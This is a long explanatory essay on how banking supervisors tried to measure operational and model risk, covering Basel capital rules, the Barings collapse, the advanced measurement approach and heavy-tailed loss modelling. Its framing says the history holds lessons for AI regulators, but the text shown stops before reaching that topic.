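# How banking supervisors tried to measure operational risk and model risk, and what this shows AI regulators

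## Bank capital and the two risks that are hard to measure

Operational risk is the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on models that are wrong or misused. Bank supervisors, the officials who oversee the safety of banks, have worked on these two risks for about thirty years without the kind of numbers they have for bad loans. Much of this work was done through the US banking agencies and the Basel Committee, where supervisors from different countries agree on capital standards. Regulators of advanced AI also lack reliable numbers, so they may be able to learn from the banking record.

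### What capital does

A bank funds its loans and securities with money from depositors, other lenders and its owners. The owners' part is called capital, and it equals what the bank owns minus what it owes. Capital is a source of funding, not a store of cash, although people speak of banks "holding" it. Suppose a bank has $100 of loans, funded by $92 of deposits and $8 from its owners. If $5 of the loans are never repaid, the bank still has $95 to cover the $92 it owes. The owners bear the whole $5 loss. If $10 of the loans are never repaid, the bank has only $90 to cover the $92.

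The public has a stake in bank capital because governments insure deposits and central banks lend to banks in trouble. With capital, a bank's owners take losses before that safety net does, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), a primer for the US Congress. Capital requirements also limit how much a bank can lend for each dollar of its owners' money, so the right level is always in dispute.

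Supervisors set the requirement as a ratio:

capital ratio = regulatory capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

Risk-weighted assets are a bank's exposures scaled by their estimated risk. In the US rules, a Treasury bond has a weight of 0%, most first mortgages 50% and most loans to companies 100%. In an example from the Congressional Research Service, $100 of assets with a weight of 20% adds $20 to the denominator of the capital ratio, so a bank with a 6% requirement needs $1.20 of capital for those assets. It would need $6 for $100 lent to a company at the 100% weight.

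The Basel Committee's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements* sets three minimums. Common equity, which is mostly ordinary shares and retained profits, must be at least 4.5% of risk-weighted assets. Common equity plus certain other instruments that absorb losses almost as well must be at least 6%, and the total including a still wider class must be at least 8%. There is also a buffer of 2.5% in common equity above these minimums. A US bank that drops below the minimums may not pay dividends, must give its supervisor a plan for restoring its capital within 45 days, and faces limits on its growth. A change in the estimated risk of a bank's business can therefore matter a great deal to its owners, even if the business itself hasn't changed.

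The estimates can be wrong. Before the 2008 crisis, banks bought highly rated mortgage securities partly because they paid more than other assets with the same risk weight, and the securities then lost far more than expected. For this reason, US regulators also apply a leverage ratio, which divides capital by total assets without weighting them for risk. This measure is cruder, but it is harder for banks to game by choosing the riskiest assets that share a risk weight.

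Operational risk poses an awkward problem for this arithmetic, because there is no asset to weight. Nobody can point to the $100 of "fraud exposure" on a balance sheet. The Basel rules get round this by working backwards. They produce a capital amount in money and multiply it by 12.5 (the reciprocal of 8%) to turn it into risk-weighted assets, which then join the others:

risk-weighted assets = credit risk + market risk + operational risk

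Credit risk is the risk that borrowers fail to repay, and market risk is the risk that prices move against the bank. In a worked example from the Basel Committee, the terms are 62 for credit risk, 2 for market risk and 12 for operational risk, before applying a floor that can raise the total. The operational risk term corresponds to 0.96 of capital at the 8% minimum and makes up about 16% of the sum. This is within the usual range, which *Bank Capital For Operational Risk* (Ames, Schuermann and Scott, 2015) puts at roughly 10 to 30 per cent of a bank's total risk. The sum has no separate term for model risk.

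### Rules, guidance and the examiner's judgement

The Basel Committee cannot make law. Its members agree on standards, and each country then writes its own version into its rules. In the United States three agencies do this: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises nationally chartered banks.

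The Basel standards have three "pillars". Pillar 1 is the minimum capital that the rules require of every bank, set by the ratios above. Under Pillar 2, supervisory review, each bank assesses how much capital its own risks call for. Supervisors examine that assessment, can require more than the minimum, and should step in before capital runs short. Pillar 3 is public disclosure. *Pillar 2 framework* (2019), a summary from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee, describes Pillar 2 as a principles-based standard that relies on sound supervisory judgement.

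Pillar 2 covers risks that Pillar 1 captures badly or not at all. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory review process* acknowledges that banks cannot measure every risk precisely, but still asks for a process to estimate those risks. It also warns that capital is no substitute for fixing inadequate controls. This warning is particularly relevant to operational risk, because more capital helps a bank survive a fraud but does not prevent further fraud.

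Supervisors apply the pillars through regulations and guidance, which differ greatly in legal force. A regulation is binding, so a bank that misses its capital ratio has broken a rule and faces consequences. Guidance sets out what an agency regards as good practice. The Federal Reserve's *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021) confirms that guidance creates no legal obligation and that examiners will not criticise a bank for "non-compliance" with it.

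Supervisors also rely on examiners, the agency staff who inspect a bank's activities, finances and risk management. Examiners assign confidential ratings, which the Federal Reserve says reflect "overall supervisory judgment", and can issue "matters requiring attention", findings that go to the bank's board and that the bank must correct. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and FDIC, sets no enforceable standards, but a footnote says supervisors may still act where poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. A bank may therefore depart from the guidance, but an examiner has to judge whether its management of model risk has led to either of these.

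How much discretion examiners should have is still unsettled. The OCC and FDIC narrowed it in a rule that took effect on 2 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). Except for violations of law, examiners can now issue a "matter requiring attention" only for an imprudent practice that has caused material financial harm, could reasonably be expected to cause it, or puts the deposit insurance fund at material risk. For the more serious finding of an "unsafe or unsound practice", future harm must be "likely". The agencies had asked for comment on a minimum probability, such as 10% or 51%, but declined to set one because, they said, nobody can quantify the probability of future events with precision. Some commenters had objected to the "likely" standard altogether, because supervisors who wait until harm is likely may act too late and may be unable to address rare but very large losses. The Federal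 Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

### Two definitions, with examples

The Basel Committee's *Definitions and application* defines operational risk as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events". The definition includes legal risk, such as fines, penalties and private settlements, but excludes reputational risk and strategic risk, such as losses from a bad acquisition.

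Suppose a bank neglects to install security updates, and criminals lock its systems with ransomware. Customers cannot reach their money, and the bank pays for the investigation, the repairs and perhaps lawsuits, even though no borrower has defaulted and no market price has moved.

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, defines a model as a quantitative method that uses theory, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. Banks use models to decide whom to lend to, to value what they own and to work out how much capital they need. Model risk arises because a model can contain an error, anywhere from its theory to its computer code, or because someone can use a model for the wrong job, even if it contains no error.

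A bank might estimate the chance of default from years of loans to salaried employees, then apply the same model to the self-employed, whose incomes follow different patterns. Its lending decisions may be bad even if every equation is correct. The Federal Reserve and OCC single out the use of existing models for new products or markets, and note that the same problem can arise by accident when customers or markets change but the model does not.

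The two risks overlap. A bank that uses a model to calculate its capital for operational risk takes on model risk, because an error in the model can leave the bank with too little capital to cover its other operational failures.

### Why loans and trades are easier

A bank with a hundred thousand mortgages sees defaults every month. It can sort them by income, region or size of deposit, compare them with last year's, and correct its estimates. The loss on any one loan cannot exceed what the borrower owes. For market risk, the bank has prices, often daily, and can usually sell or offset a position it dislikes. Its estimates of both risks can still be wrong, as the mortgage securities showed, but it has a steady supply of evidence to check them against.

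Operational risk is much harder to measure. Ames and colleagues point out that it is part of every activity and product of a bank, so the bank cannot get rid of it by selling a position. The data are poorer, and extreme losses are larger relative to ordinary ones, so small changes in the data dramatically change a model's output. The losses also have no natural ceiling. A bank knows how much it lent to a customer, but not how much a court might make it pay for the way it sold the loan.

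It is hard even to say what data on model risk would consist of. When a faulty model approves a loan that defaults, the bank's accounts show only a credit loss, and they have no entry for good customers the model turned away. The Federal Reserve and OCC accept that banks can sometimes quantify a model's uncertainty, for instance with a confidence interval around its estimate, but can sometimes assess it only qualitatively. They also warn that users may think model risk is low just because decisions have turned out well so far. Good results are weak evidence of low risk if the conditions that would expose the model's flaws have not yet occurred.

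### Quantiles, heavy tails and the 99.9% standard

To set capital for a risk, a supervisor has to say how bad a year the bank should be able to survive. The usual tool is a quantile. Imagine a thousand possible versions of next year for one bank, and line them up by total operational loss, smallest first. The 50% quantile is the loss in the middle of the line. The 99.9% quantile is the loss that only one of the thousand years exceeds. In symbols, if Z is next year's total loss, it is the amount K for which

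Pr(Z > K) = 0.001

A 99.9% standard means holding enough capital to cover a bank's losses in all but one of a thousand possible versions of next year. Although the standard covers only one year, applying it requires a judgment about events far rarer than any in the bank's own records.

How far K lies above an average year depends on the tail of the distribution, the part that describes extreme outcomes. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as wealth, a few very large cases make up much of the total. If the richest person in the country joins a thousand others in a hall, the average wealth in the hall becomes roughly that person's fortune divided by a thousand. Height has a thin tail, so adding the tallest person in the country would hardly change the average height in the hall.

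Operational losses are distributed like wealth, with many small amounts and a few enormous ones. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016), in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*, simulated a small bank with about 1,000 losses a year. About 990 of these average 10,000 euros each, and the other ten or so come from a heavy-tailed distribution. Their settings imply that this second group has a median loss of about 22,000 euros but an average of about half a million, because rare losses are enormous. The bank loses 15 million euros in an average year, while the 99.9% quantile of its annual losses is 260 million, about seventeen times as much.

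Without the ten heavy-tailed losses, the same settings give an average of about 10 million euros and a 99.9% quantile of only about 11 million. So almost all of the capital figure comes from 1% of the losses, and it depends on the size of events the bank may never have experienced.

Such a figure is harder to check than one for market risk. If a trading desk estimates the loss it should exceed on one day in a hundred, it should see two or three worse days in a year of about 250 trading days. If it sees twenty, the estimate is bad. A bank with ten years of operational loss data has only about a 1% chance of finding even one year with losses above a correct 99.9% quantile. A record with no such year is therefore to be expected whether the estimate is right or several times too low.

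### A number or a process

Supervisors treated the two risks differently. The Basel Committee required a capital figure for operational risk, and its advanced measurement approach (AMA) let a bank calculate its own figure at the 99.9% confidence level, subject to its supervisor's approval. For model risk, the US agencies issued SR 11-7, which called on banks to test their models, have independent people challenge them and control their use, but did not ask for a capital figure.

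If supervisors can put a number on a risk, they can include it in the capital ratio, where a shortfall has automatic consequences, and compare one bank with another. Both uses depend on the number being roughly right. A bank may also have little reason to improve its controls if better controls do not lower the number, which particularly worried Ames and colleagues about the US capital rules. Supervisors can instead inspect a bank's process for managing a risk without knowing the risk's size. But then they have to judge whether the challenge to a model was serious or only well documented, and even if the process is good, they still do not know how much risk is left.

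## 1995 to 2006: Basel II lets banks model their own operational risk

### The collapse of Barings

On 26 February 1995, administrators took control of Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old. Nick Leeson, who ran its futures subsidiary in Singapore, had permission to exploit price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, which should have carried little risk. For two and a half years he had also been betting on the direction of Japanese share and bond prices and hiding the losses in secret accounts. The losses came to £827 million, or £927 million with the cost of closing his positions, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). The group's capital was about £350 million.

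Barings lost the money because prices moved against it, but the official inquiry, the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), blamed an almost total failure of controls. Leeson ran both the trading desk and the back office that recorded its trades, so he could falsify the records. An internal audit in August 1994 had identified many of the weaknesses, but management acted on it slowly or not at all. Managers also didn't ask how low-risk trading could at one point bring in more than 60% of the revenue from the group's derivatives business.

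Barings' hidden losses were a little over £200 million at the end of 1994, and the bank might have survived them. Its draft accounts for that year showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million. Most of the later losses came in the last two weeks of February 1995, and a quarter of the eventual total came on a single day. The Reserve Bank of Australia concluded that supervisors would not usually get early warning of such losses from statistical returns, and should look instead at how a bank identifies, measures and manages its risks.

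### From "other risks" to a capital charge

The Barings losses did not fit the two categories that banks then used, market risk and credit risk. According to Peters and colleagues, the term "operational risk" became popular after the collapse and at first meant any risk that was neither market risk nor credit risk. Banks could not tell from this definition what to look for.

The Basel Committee interviewed about thirty large banks and published the results in *Operational Risk Management* (1998). Many of the banks still defined operational risk as any risk other than credit or market risk, and few measured it regularly. They tracked indicators such as audit ratings, transaction volumes and error rates, but nobody had shown a clear statistical link between these and the size or frequency of losses. Most had seen few large losses, and only a handful admitted to any. Most also agreed that it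 was too early for supervisors to prescribe a way of measuring the risk, and preferred that they press for better management of it.

The Committee nevertheless proposed a capital charge in June 1999. Shirreff reported in the Euromoney article *Risk management* that the Committee was still calling the category "other risks", and that bankers feared a quick formula based on turnover or assets. The bankers argued that the risk depended on the quality of a bank's management and systems and had little to do with the bank's size.

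This objection was also an argument for internal models. A formula based on size requires the same capital from two equally large banks, even if one lets its traders keep their own records. The Committee wanted a "risk-sensitive" capital charge that would rise and fall with each bank's risks. It also wanted banks to divide the resulting capital among their business lines, so that a manager with poor controls would have to earn a return on more capital than a manager with good ones. Several of the banks interviewed in 1998 had also liked this idea. The Committee had set a precedent in 1996 by allowing banks to use their own models for market risk.

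In 2001, before it had much data, the Committee said that operational risk should account for about 12% of minimum regulatory capital. Banks were setting aside about 15% of their capital for it on average, but most had chosen their figure from the top down, without loss records to check it against.

The Basel Committee then surveyed banks in *QIS 2* (2001), which asked them to sort three years of losses by line of business and type of event. Thirty banks in 11 countries reported their losses from 1998 to 2000, and retail banking accounted for 67.4% of these losses. American Banker's *In Survey, Basel Tries to Quantify Operational Risk* described the survey as the start of an effort to answer critics of the capital charge with numbers. A further exercise in 2002 collected data on 47,269 losses of more than €10,000 that 89 banks had in 2001.

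### Three ways to calculate the charge

The Basel II text that the BIS published in June 2004 offered three methods for measuring operational risk and encouraged banks to move from the simpler to the more advanced. The Basel Committee's *Basel II* (2006) combined that text with older standards and added nothing new.

Under the basic indicator approach, a bank's capital for operational risk was 15% of its average gross income over three years, leaving out any year in which gross income was zero or negative:

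K = 0.15 × (sum of positive annual gross income) ÷ n

Here n is the number of years with positive gross income. A bank with gross income of €900 million, minus €100 million and €1,100 million over three years would leave out the negative year, average the other two and need €150 million of capital. Gross income means net interest income plus other net income, before operating expenses. So a bank could have dismissed half its control staff without changing its capital requirement.

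The standardised approach split gross income among eight business lines and applied to each its own percentage: 18% for corporate finance, trading and sales, and payment and settlement; 15% for commercial banking and agency services; and 12% for retail banking, asset management and retail brokerage. The bank added up the eight charges for each year, counted a negative total as zero, and averaged the totals over three years. A bank with gross income of €600 million a year from retail banking and €400 million from trading would need €144 million of capital, compared with €150 million under the basic approach. The percentages represented the industry's typical losses in each line, so the charge reflected a bank's mix of business but not how well the bank ran it.

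Under the third option, the AMA, a bank used its own model instead of a formula. The Committee expected internationally active banks, and others with large operational risks, to use something more advanced than the basic approach. US regulators went further in their proposed rules, expecting large internationally active banks to use internal models. A bank could use the AMA for part of its business and a simpler method for the rest, but once approved for the AMA, it could not return to a simpler method without permission.

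### What the AMA required

A bank's operational risk measure had to meet a standard comparable to a 99.9% quantile of losses over one year. The BIS text did not specify a method or the shape of the loss distribution, because techniques were still developing, but it required the bank to show that its approach captured severe "tail" losses. Capital had to cover the expected loss and the unexpected loss above it. The bank could leave out the expected loss if it showed that it already accounted for it elsewhere, for example in its pricing or budgets.

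The bank also had to be able to sort its past losses into a grid. One side had the eight business lines, and the other had seven types of event:

- internal fraud, by the bank's own staff
- external fraud, by outsiders
- employment practices, including safety at work
- clients, products and business practices, such as misleading sales
- damage to buildings and other physical assets
- interruptions to business and failures of systems
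- mistakes in carrying out and processing transactions

This makes 56 cells. Leeson's losses would be classed as internal fraud in trading and sales. They would count as operational losses even though market prices produced them, because Basel II treated losses that involved both operational and market risk as operational. Losses that involved both operational and credit risk were treated as credit losses for capital purposes. For example, if a borrower defaulted and the bank found that it had mishandled the collateral, the loss remained a credit loss.

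Every AMA system had to use four inputs. The first was internal data on the bank's own losses above a threshold such as €10,000. The bank needed at least five years of these data, or three when it first moved to the AMA. The second was external data on losses at other banks, which came from public sources or industry pools and mainly supplied examples of severe events that a single bank seldom sees. The third was scenario analysis, in which experienced managers and risk specialists estimated how large a plausible disaster might be. The fourth was the bank's business environment and internal controls, including changes such as rising transaction volumes or a better system of checks.

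Basel II let each bank decide how to weight the four elements, but the bank had to document and justify its choice. It acknowledged that a 99.9% estimate based mainly on loss data could be unreliable where losses were few and heavy-tailed, and said that scenarios and control factors might then play the larger part. Those cases matter most for capital, so the capital figure could depend heavily on expert judgement where the standard was most demanding.

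The reward for good management also depended largely on the fourth input, control factors. Better controls take years to show up in a bank's loss record and do not show up in other banks' losses. The Committee hoped that control factors would reflect improvements sooner. It wanted banks to justify each factor as a meaningful driver of risk and to check the results against actual losses over time. In interviews in 1998, the Committee had found little research linking such factors to losses.

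The bank also needed an independent operational risk function, involvement by its board, regular reviews by auditors, and a measurement system that it used in its daily management as well as to calculate its capital. The supervisor would monitor the system for a period before accepting its results. Insurance could reduce the capital charge by up to 20%.

### The loss distribution approach

Most AMA banks used the loss distribution approach, which resembles the way insurers model claims. It treats the number of losses and their size as separate questions, and then combines the answers. If N is the number of losses in a year and X₁, X₂ and so on are their sizes, the annual loss is

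Z = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

The number of losses, N, and their sizes are both random. Peters and colleagues simulated a small bank and a medium-sized one, each with an average of 990 low-severity and 10 high-severity losses a year.

The bank first models loss frequency, the number of losses it will have in a year. Banks usually use the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently and at a constant average rate. If a bank averages 10 high-severity losses a year, most years will have between 4 and 16.

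*Severity.* The bank then fits a distribution to the size of a single loss. In the example, the low-severity losses average €100,000 each. The high-severity losses follow a lognormal distribution, which means that the natural logarithm of a loss follows a bell curve, here with a mean (μ) of 12 and a standard deviation (σ) of 2.5. The median of these losses is exp(12), or about €163,000, so a typical one is not much bigger than a low-severity loss. But a few very large losses raise the average to exp(12 + 2.5²/2), or about €3.7 million.

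*Aggregation.* The average annual loss is easy to work out:

990 × €0.1 million + 10 × €3.7 million = €136 million

The full distribution of Z has no such simple formula, so banks usually simulate it. A computer randomly draws how many losses occur in one imaginary year, draws a size for each, and adds up the sizes. It then repeats this for perhaps a million more years.

*Quantile.* Finally, the bank takes the 99.9% quantile of the simulated annual losses. For this bank it is €1,841 million, between 13 and 14 times the average annual loss. The capital requirement is this amount minus any expected loss that the bank already provides for.

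By default, Basel II required a bank that modeled several cells of the grid separately to add their capital figures together, which amounts to assuming that all the cells have their worst year at once. Because that is unlikely, a bank could hold less capital if it convinced its supervisor that its estimates of the correlations between cells were sound, including in periods of stress.

### Why one loss nearly determines the answer

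It is possible to get close to €1,841 million without a simulation. When losses are heavy-tailed, a catastrophic year is usually one that contains a single catastrophic loss, and not one in which many moderate losses happened to coincide. So for a very large amount K, the chance that the year's total exceeds K is roughly the chance that one of the 10 high-severity losses does:

Pr(Z > K) ≈ 10 × Pr(X > K)

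The left-hand side has to be 0.001, so Pr(X > K) has to be 0.0001. In other words, the one-in-a-thousand year corresponds to a one-in-ten-thousand loss. On a bell curve, the point with one chance in ten thousand of being exceeded lies 3.72 standard deviations above the mean. Since the bell curve here describes the logarithm of the loss,

K ≈ exp(12 + 2.5 × 3.72) = exp(21.3) ≈ €1,780 million

This is the first and by far the largest term of the single-loss approximation, and it is about 3% below the simulated figure. The full formula adds the average annual total of the high-severity losses, €37 million, which brings the estimate to about €1,817 million.

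The simulated figure is not exact either. Peters and colleagues report a simulated quantile of €1,870 million for the 10 high-severity losses alone. Adding the other 990 losses cannot lower the true quantile, so the lower figure for all 1,000 must reflect simulation error. An error of a few per cent is harmless, but it arises even though the simulated bank's parameters are known perfectly, which is never true of a real bank.

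The low-severity losses do not appear in the approximation, although they make up almost three-quarters of the bank's average annual cost. The result depends on how often high-severity losses happen and on the values of μ and σ. Because σ is multiplied by 3.72 inside an exponential, a small error in σ becomes a large error in capital. This sensitivity gave banks and supervisors a great deal of trouble in the following years.

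### Early evidence from the Boston Fed

These methods could work for real banks only if large losses followed a stable pattern. Each large loss seems unique, with its own rogue trader or lawsuit, and many bankers doubted that statistics could describe them well. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston produced some of the first evidence that statistics could.

Few banks had good internal records at the time, so de Fontnouvelle, DeJesus-Rueff and colleagues (2003), in *Using Loss Data to Quantify Operational Risk*, used two commercial databases of losses above $1 million, compiled from news reports and court and regulatory filings. Such data exaggerate the risk, because a large loss is more likely to become public than a small one. To correct for this, the economists assumed that each loss becomes public only if it exceeds a hidden threshold that varies from case to case, and estimated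 the thresholds together with the distribution of losses. They found that a $5 million loss had about a 10% chance of appearing in a database, an $86 million loss 50%, and a $500 million loss 80%. In the raw data, one loss in a hundred was above $300 million, but after the correction that figure fell to about $20 million.

The corrected losses fitted a Pareto distribution, which also describes the sizes of cities and of large incomes:

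Pr(loss > x) = x^(−1/b), with x in millions of dollars

The tail parameter b determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. The economists estimated it at 0.64 in one database and 0.66 in the other. At 0.65, losses above $100 million are about 35 times rarer than losses above $10 million. The estimate showed no trend when they raised the minimum loss from $1 million to as much as $10 million, and they found no sign that it depended on bank size. They described "a surprising degree of statistical regularity". But the model fit the largest losses worst. In one database, the largest loss was about $3 billion, while the model predicted $1.8 billion.

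De Fontnouvelle and colleagues then simulated a million years for a bank with 60 losses above $1 million a year. The 99.9% quantile of annual losses was $600 million if b was 0.55 and $4.0 billion if it was 0.75. The single-loss approximation also works here, giving (60 ÷ 0.001)^0.75, or about $3.8 billion, for the higher value. Over a range of plausible settings, the results were similar to the $2 billion to $7 billion in capital that some large banks were already allocating to operational risk. Deutsche Bank, for example, had disclosed €2.5 billion and JPMorgan Chase $6.8 billion. The results also suggested that operational risk would often need more capital than market risk, which banks had been modelling for years. But the agreement with banks' allocations is weak confirmation if banks had tended to set them from the top down, as the economists reported.

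The second study used banks' internal data. In *Implications of Alternative Operational Risk Modeling Techniques*, De Fontnouvelle, Jordan and Rosengren (2005) separately analysed six large international banks whose submissions to the 2002 exercise looked fairly complete. They first fitted nine distributions to all of each bank's losses. Heavy-tailed distributions often fitted well, but many of the estimates made no sense. The tail parameter was frequently 1 or more, which implies an infinite average loss, and some lognormal fits implied an average loss of less than a dollar.

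They had more success when they looked only at each bank's largest losses and corrected for a known bias in small samples. The tail parameter then ranged from 0.50 to 0.86 across the six banks and was 0.68 for all of them together, close to the 0.65 from public data. Event types also ranked similarly by severity from bank to bank. Losses involving clients, products and business practices were among the most severe, and those involving employment practices were among the least.

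This encouraged modellers because two kinds of data with different flaws, analysed in different ways, had given almost the same tail. The implied capital also looked sensible. With a Pareto tail, the median bank needed capital equal to 0.47% of its assets, or about 9% of its minimum regulatory capital, not far below the 12% the Committee had in mind. The economists regarded their figure as something of a lower bound because it used neither external data nor scenarios.

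But the study had only one year of data from each bank and could not formally rule out a lighter tail. With a lognormal tail, the median bank needed only 0.07% of its assets, less than a sixth of the Pareto estimate. Allowing the number of losses to vary more from year to year brought the two results closer together but did not settle which was right. Part of the case for the Pareto was that its estimate was closer to the 12%, which the Committee had chosen before anyone had such data. That comparison would have counted against a much lower estimate even if it were correct.

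Andrew Kuritzkes, a consultant at Mercer Oliver Wyman, commented on the study when de Fontnouvelle, Rosengren and Jordan (2007) published it as a book chapter. He found the evidence for heavy tails persuasive but was less sure about the differences between banks. He and a colleague imagined banks that each had 20 losses above $1 million a year and differed only in the tail parameter, for which they used the six values from the study. The capital requirement ranged from $208 million to $4.3 billion. With so little data, nobody could tell whether such a gap reflected real differences in risk or only measurement error. Kuritzkes thought it "too early to tell" whether the results were a reasonable basis for setting individual banks' capital. His comment appeared in January 2007, two and a half years after the Basel II text that allowed banks to do so.

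## 2004 to 2015: why the one-in-a-thousand-year figure could not be trusted

Over the next decade, it became clear that measurement error alone could make banks' capital figures differ twentyfold, the same gap as in Kuritzkes's example. Banks also had to choose between models that gave very different results, use data on losses that might have little to do with their current business, and get the results approved by supervisors who differed on what to accept.

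### Too few large losses

The medium-sized bank that Peters and colleagues simulated has about 10 high-severity losses a year, with μ = 12 and σ = 2.5, and its 99.9% quantile is €1,841 million. They also simulated the same bank with σ = 2.8. Its average annual loss rises by a third, from €136 million to €181 million, but its quantile almost triples, to €5,457 million. The single-loss approximation gives nearly the same answer:

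K ≈ exp(12 + 2.8 × 3.72) ≈ €5,430 million

A risk manager would struggle to distinguish these two banks by their loss records. The median high-severity loss is about €163,000 at both. One high-severity loss in ten exceeds €4.0 million at the first bank and €5.9 million at the second, but each bank has only about one loss that large a year.

A real bank has to estimate σ. The five years of internal data that Basel II required would give this bank about 50 high-severity losses. For n lognormal losses, the standard error of σ (the typical size of the estimation error) is roughly

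σ ÷ √(2n) = 2.5 ÷ √100 = 0.25

About two times in three, the estimate will fall within one standard error of the true value, and about 19 times in 20 within two. The approximation then gives these capital figures for the same bank:

| Estimate of σ | Distance from the true value | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | two standard errors too low | €0.3 billion |
| 2.25 | one standard error too low | €0.7 billion |
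| 2.50 | correct | €1.8 billion |
| 2.75 | one standard error too high | €4.5 billion |
| 3.00 | two standard errors too high | €11.4 billion |

This test is generous because it assumes the bank knows μ and how often losses occur, and is right that loss sizes are lognormal. More data would help only slowly, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of losses. The bank would need about 4,800 high-severity losses for one standard error to change the capital figure by no more than 10%. At 10 a year, collecting them would take 480 years, and the bank and its risks would have to stay the same throughout.

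Ames and two colleagues found the same problem in disguised data from a US bank that used the AMA. For one category of losses, they plotted how well each combination of μ and σ fitted the data. The plot had a long ridge, because a distribution with a lower centre and a wider spread fitted almost as well as one with a higher centre and a narrower spread. Sufficiently informative data would have produced a single sharp peak. The data gave no basis for choosing between the points on the ridge, but three of them implied capital of $500 million, $1 billion and $5 billion. Ames and Schuermann worked at Oliver Wyman, a consultancy that advised banks on such models, and the three described this kind of result as all too common.

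### Eleven methods, seven banks

These calculations take the shape of the distribution as given, but Basel II left that choice to the banks.

US regulators collected loss records from 23 institutions in 2004. *A Tale of Tails* (Dutta and Perry, 2006) used the seven that had reported at least 1,000 losses. The others had reported far fewer, with a median below 200, but even these seven typically had only two or three years of usable records. Dutta and Perry estimated each bank's 99.9% quantile with eleven methods, including those the banks had reported using. They judged each method mainly by whether it fitted the data and gave a realistic capital figure, which they defined as less than 3% of the bank's assets. The 3% limit was loose, since it was about eight times the median figure that banks had reported.

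Three thin-tailed distributions failed the statistical tests at almost every bank. Several heavy-tailed ones fitted the data from many of the banks but gave absurd results. Some estimates based on the lognormal and the generalised Pareto, a flexible relative of the Pareto distribution, exceeded 100,000% of the bank's assets.

The worst results came from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics designed for rare events. It rests on a theorem that, for a wide range of loss distributions, losses above a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. A modeller can therefore ignore the thousands of small losses and fit only the tail. Five of the seven banks used some version of this approach. But the theorem does not specify how high the threshold must be, and the capital figure depended heavily on where Dutta and Perry put it. Almost every threshold passed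 the statistical tests, so they were little help in choosing one. With the top 5% of losses treated as the tail, the capital estimates for three banks exceeded their total assets. The method produced reasonable figures for only two of the seven.

Dutta and Perry preferred a distribution called the g-and-h. It starts with a draw Z from a standard bell curve and stretches it:

loss = a + b × [(exp(gZ) − 1) ÷ g] × exp(hZ²/2)

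Here a and b set the location and scale, g makes the distribution lopsided, and h makes the tail heavier. If h is zero, the result is a shifted and rescaled lognormal. The g-and-h distribution fitted the losses of all seven banks and gave realistic capital figures for each, with a median of 0.79% of assets. The only other method with realistic figures for every bank was to draw repeatedly from the bank's own past losses without fitting a distribution. Its median was 0.27%, about a third as much. However, this method assumes that no future loss will exceed the largest so far.

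From this, Dutta and Perry concluded that operational risk could be modelled, that losses at different banks had something in common, and that supervisors might use the g-and-h as a benchmark. The consistency across seven banks is evidence for the g-and-h. However, they had selected methods partly by whether the capital looked realistic, so the realistic figures are weak evidence that the g-and-h measures the risk correctly. They also judged its fit only from plots, because a formal test was too hard to compute. For two of the banks, they needed extra parameters.

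Estimates of how heavy the tail was also differed widely for some of the same banks. Degen, Embrechts and Lambrigger (2007), in *The Quantitative Modeling of Operational Risk*, proved that a g-and-h distribution eventually behaves like a Pareto distribution whose tail parameter is h. Dutta and Perry had fitted values of h from 0.10 to 0.35 to whole banks, while extreme value methods had put the tail parameter above 1 for several of them. Degen and colleagues showed what could explain the gap. If losses follow a g-and-h, they approach the Pareto shape so slowly that extreme value methods can be badly wrong about high quantiles. The proof doesn't show that real losses follow a g-and-h, and Degen and colleagues had no bank data to check this. They considered the 99.9% level the most critical of Basel II's constraints and thought it questionable, for the time being, whether a loss distribution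 approach could be reliable.

### Losses with an infinite average

Under the Pareto formula from the Boston Fed's work, the average loss is infinite if the tail parameter b is above 1. Losses ten times as large are 10^(1/b) times rarer. If b is 0.65, that is about 35 times rarer, so each tenfold step up in size adds less to the average than the step before. If b is 1.2, they are only about 7 times rarer, so each step adds more than the last and the average has no limit. In a simulation, the running average never settles, because sooner or later a new loss will exceed all the previous ones combined.

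The 99.9% quantile remains finite, so a bank can still calculate a capital figure, but the figure may be useless. Take the earlier example of a bank with 60 losses above $1 million a year, for which the single-loss approximation gives 60,000^b in millions of dollars:

| Tail parameter b | Capital |
|---|---|
| 0.65 | $1.3 billion |
| 0.75 | $3.8 billion |
| 1.00 | $60 billion |
| 1.20 | $540 billion |

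Such tail parameters were common. Moscadelli (2004), in *The Modelling of Operational Risk*, analysed the losses from the Basel Committee's 2002 exercise, pooling the banks' data within each of eight business lines. The fitted tails had an infinite mean in six of the eight. Degen and colleagues note that the capital figures nevertheless looked reasonable for the pooled data. The figures supported the overall charge of 15% of gross income, but they differed between business lines by more than the Committee's range of 12% to 18% allowed. Dutta and Perry applied extreme value methods to each bank separately and got an infinite mean for over half of them, whatever threshold they chose.

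No bank can lose an infinite amount, so a model with an infinite average loss had to be wrong, but it was hard to say why. Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006), in *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk*, warned of the consequences of using such models for risk management. One explanation they offered was contamination, in which a data set mixes losses from different processes. Dutta and Perry suspected that the samples were too small for the theory to apply. When they analysed one type of event at a time, which should have reduced contamination, the figures for clients, products and business practices were still unreasonably high. They also cited simulations in which extreme value methods overestimated the tail parameter of lognormal losses even in fairly large samples. A modeller could make the average finite by capping the size of a loss, but the capital figure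 would then depend on the cap, which could not be estimated from the data.

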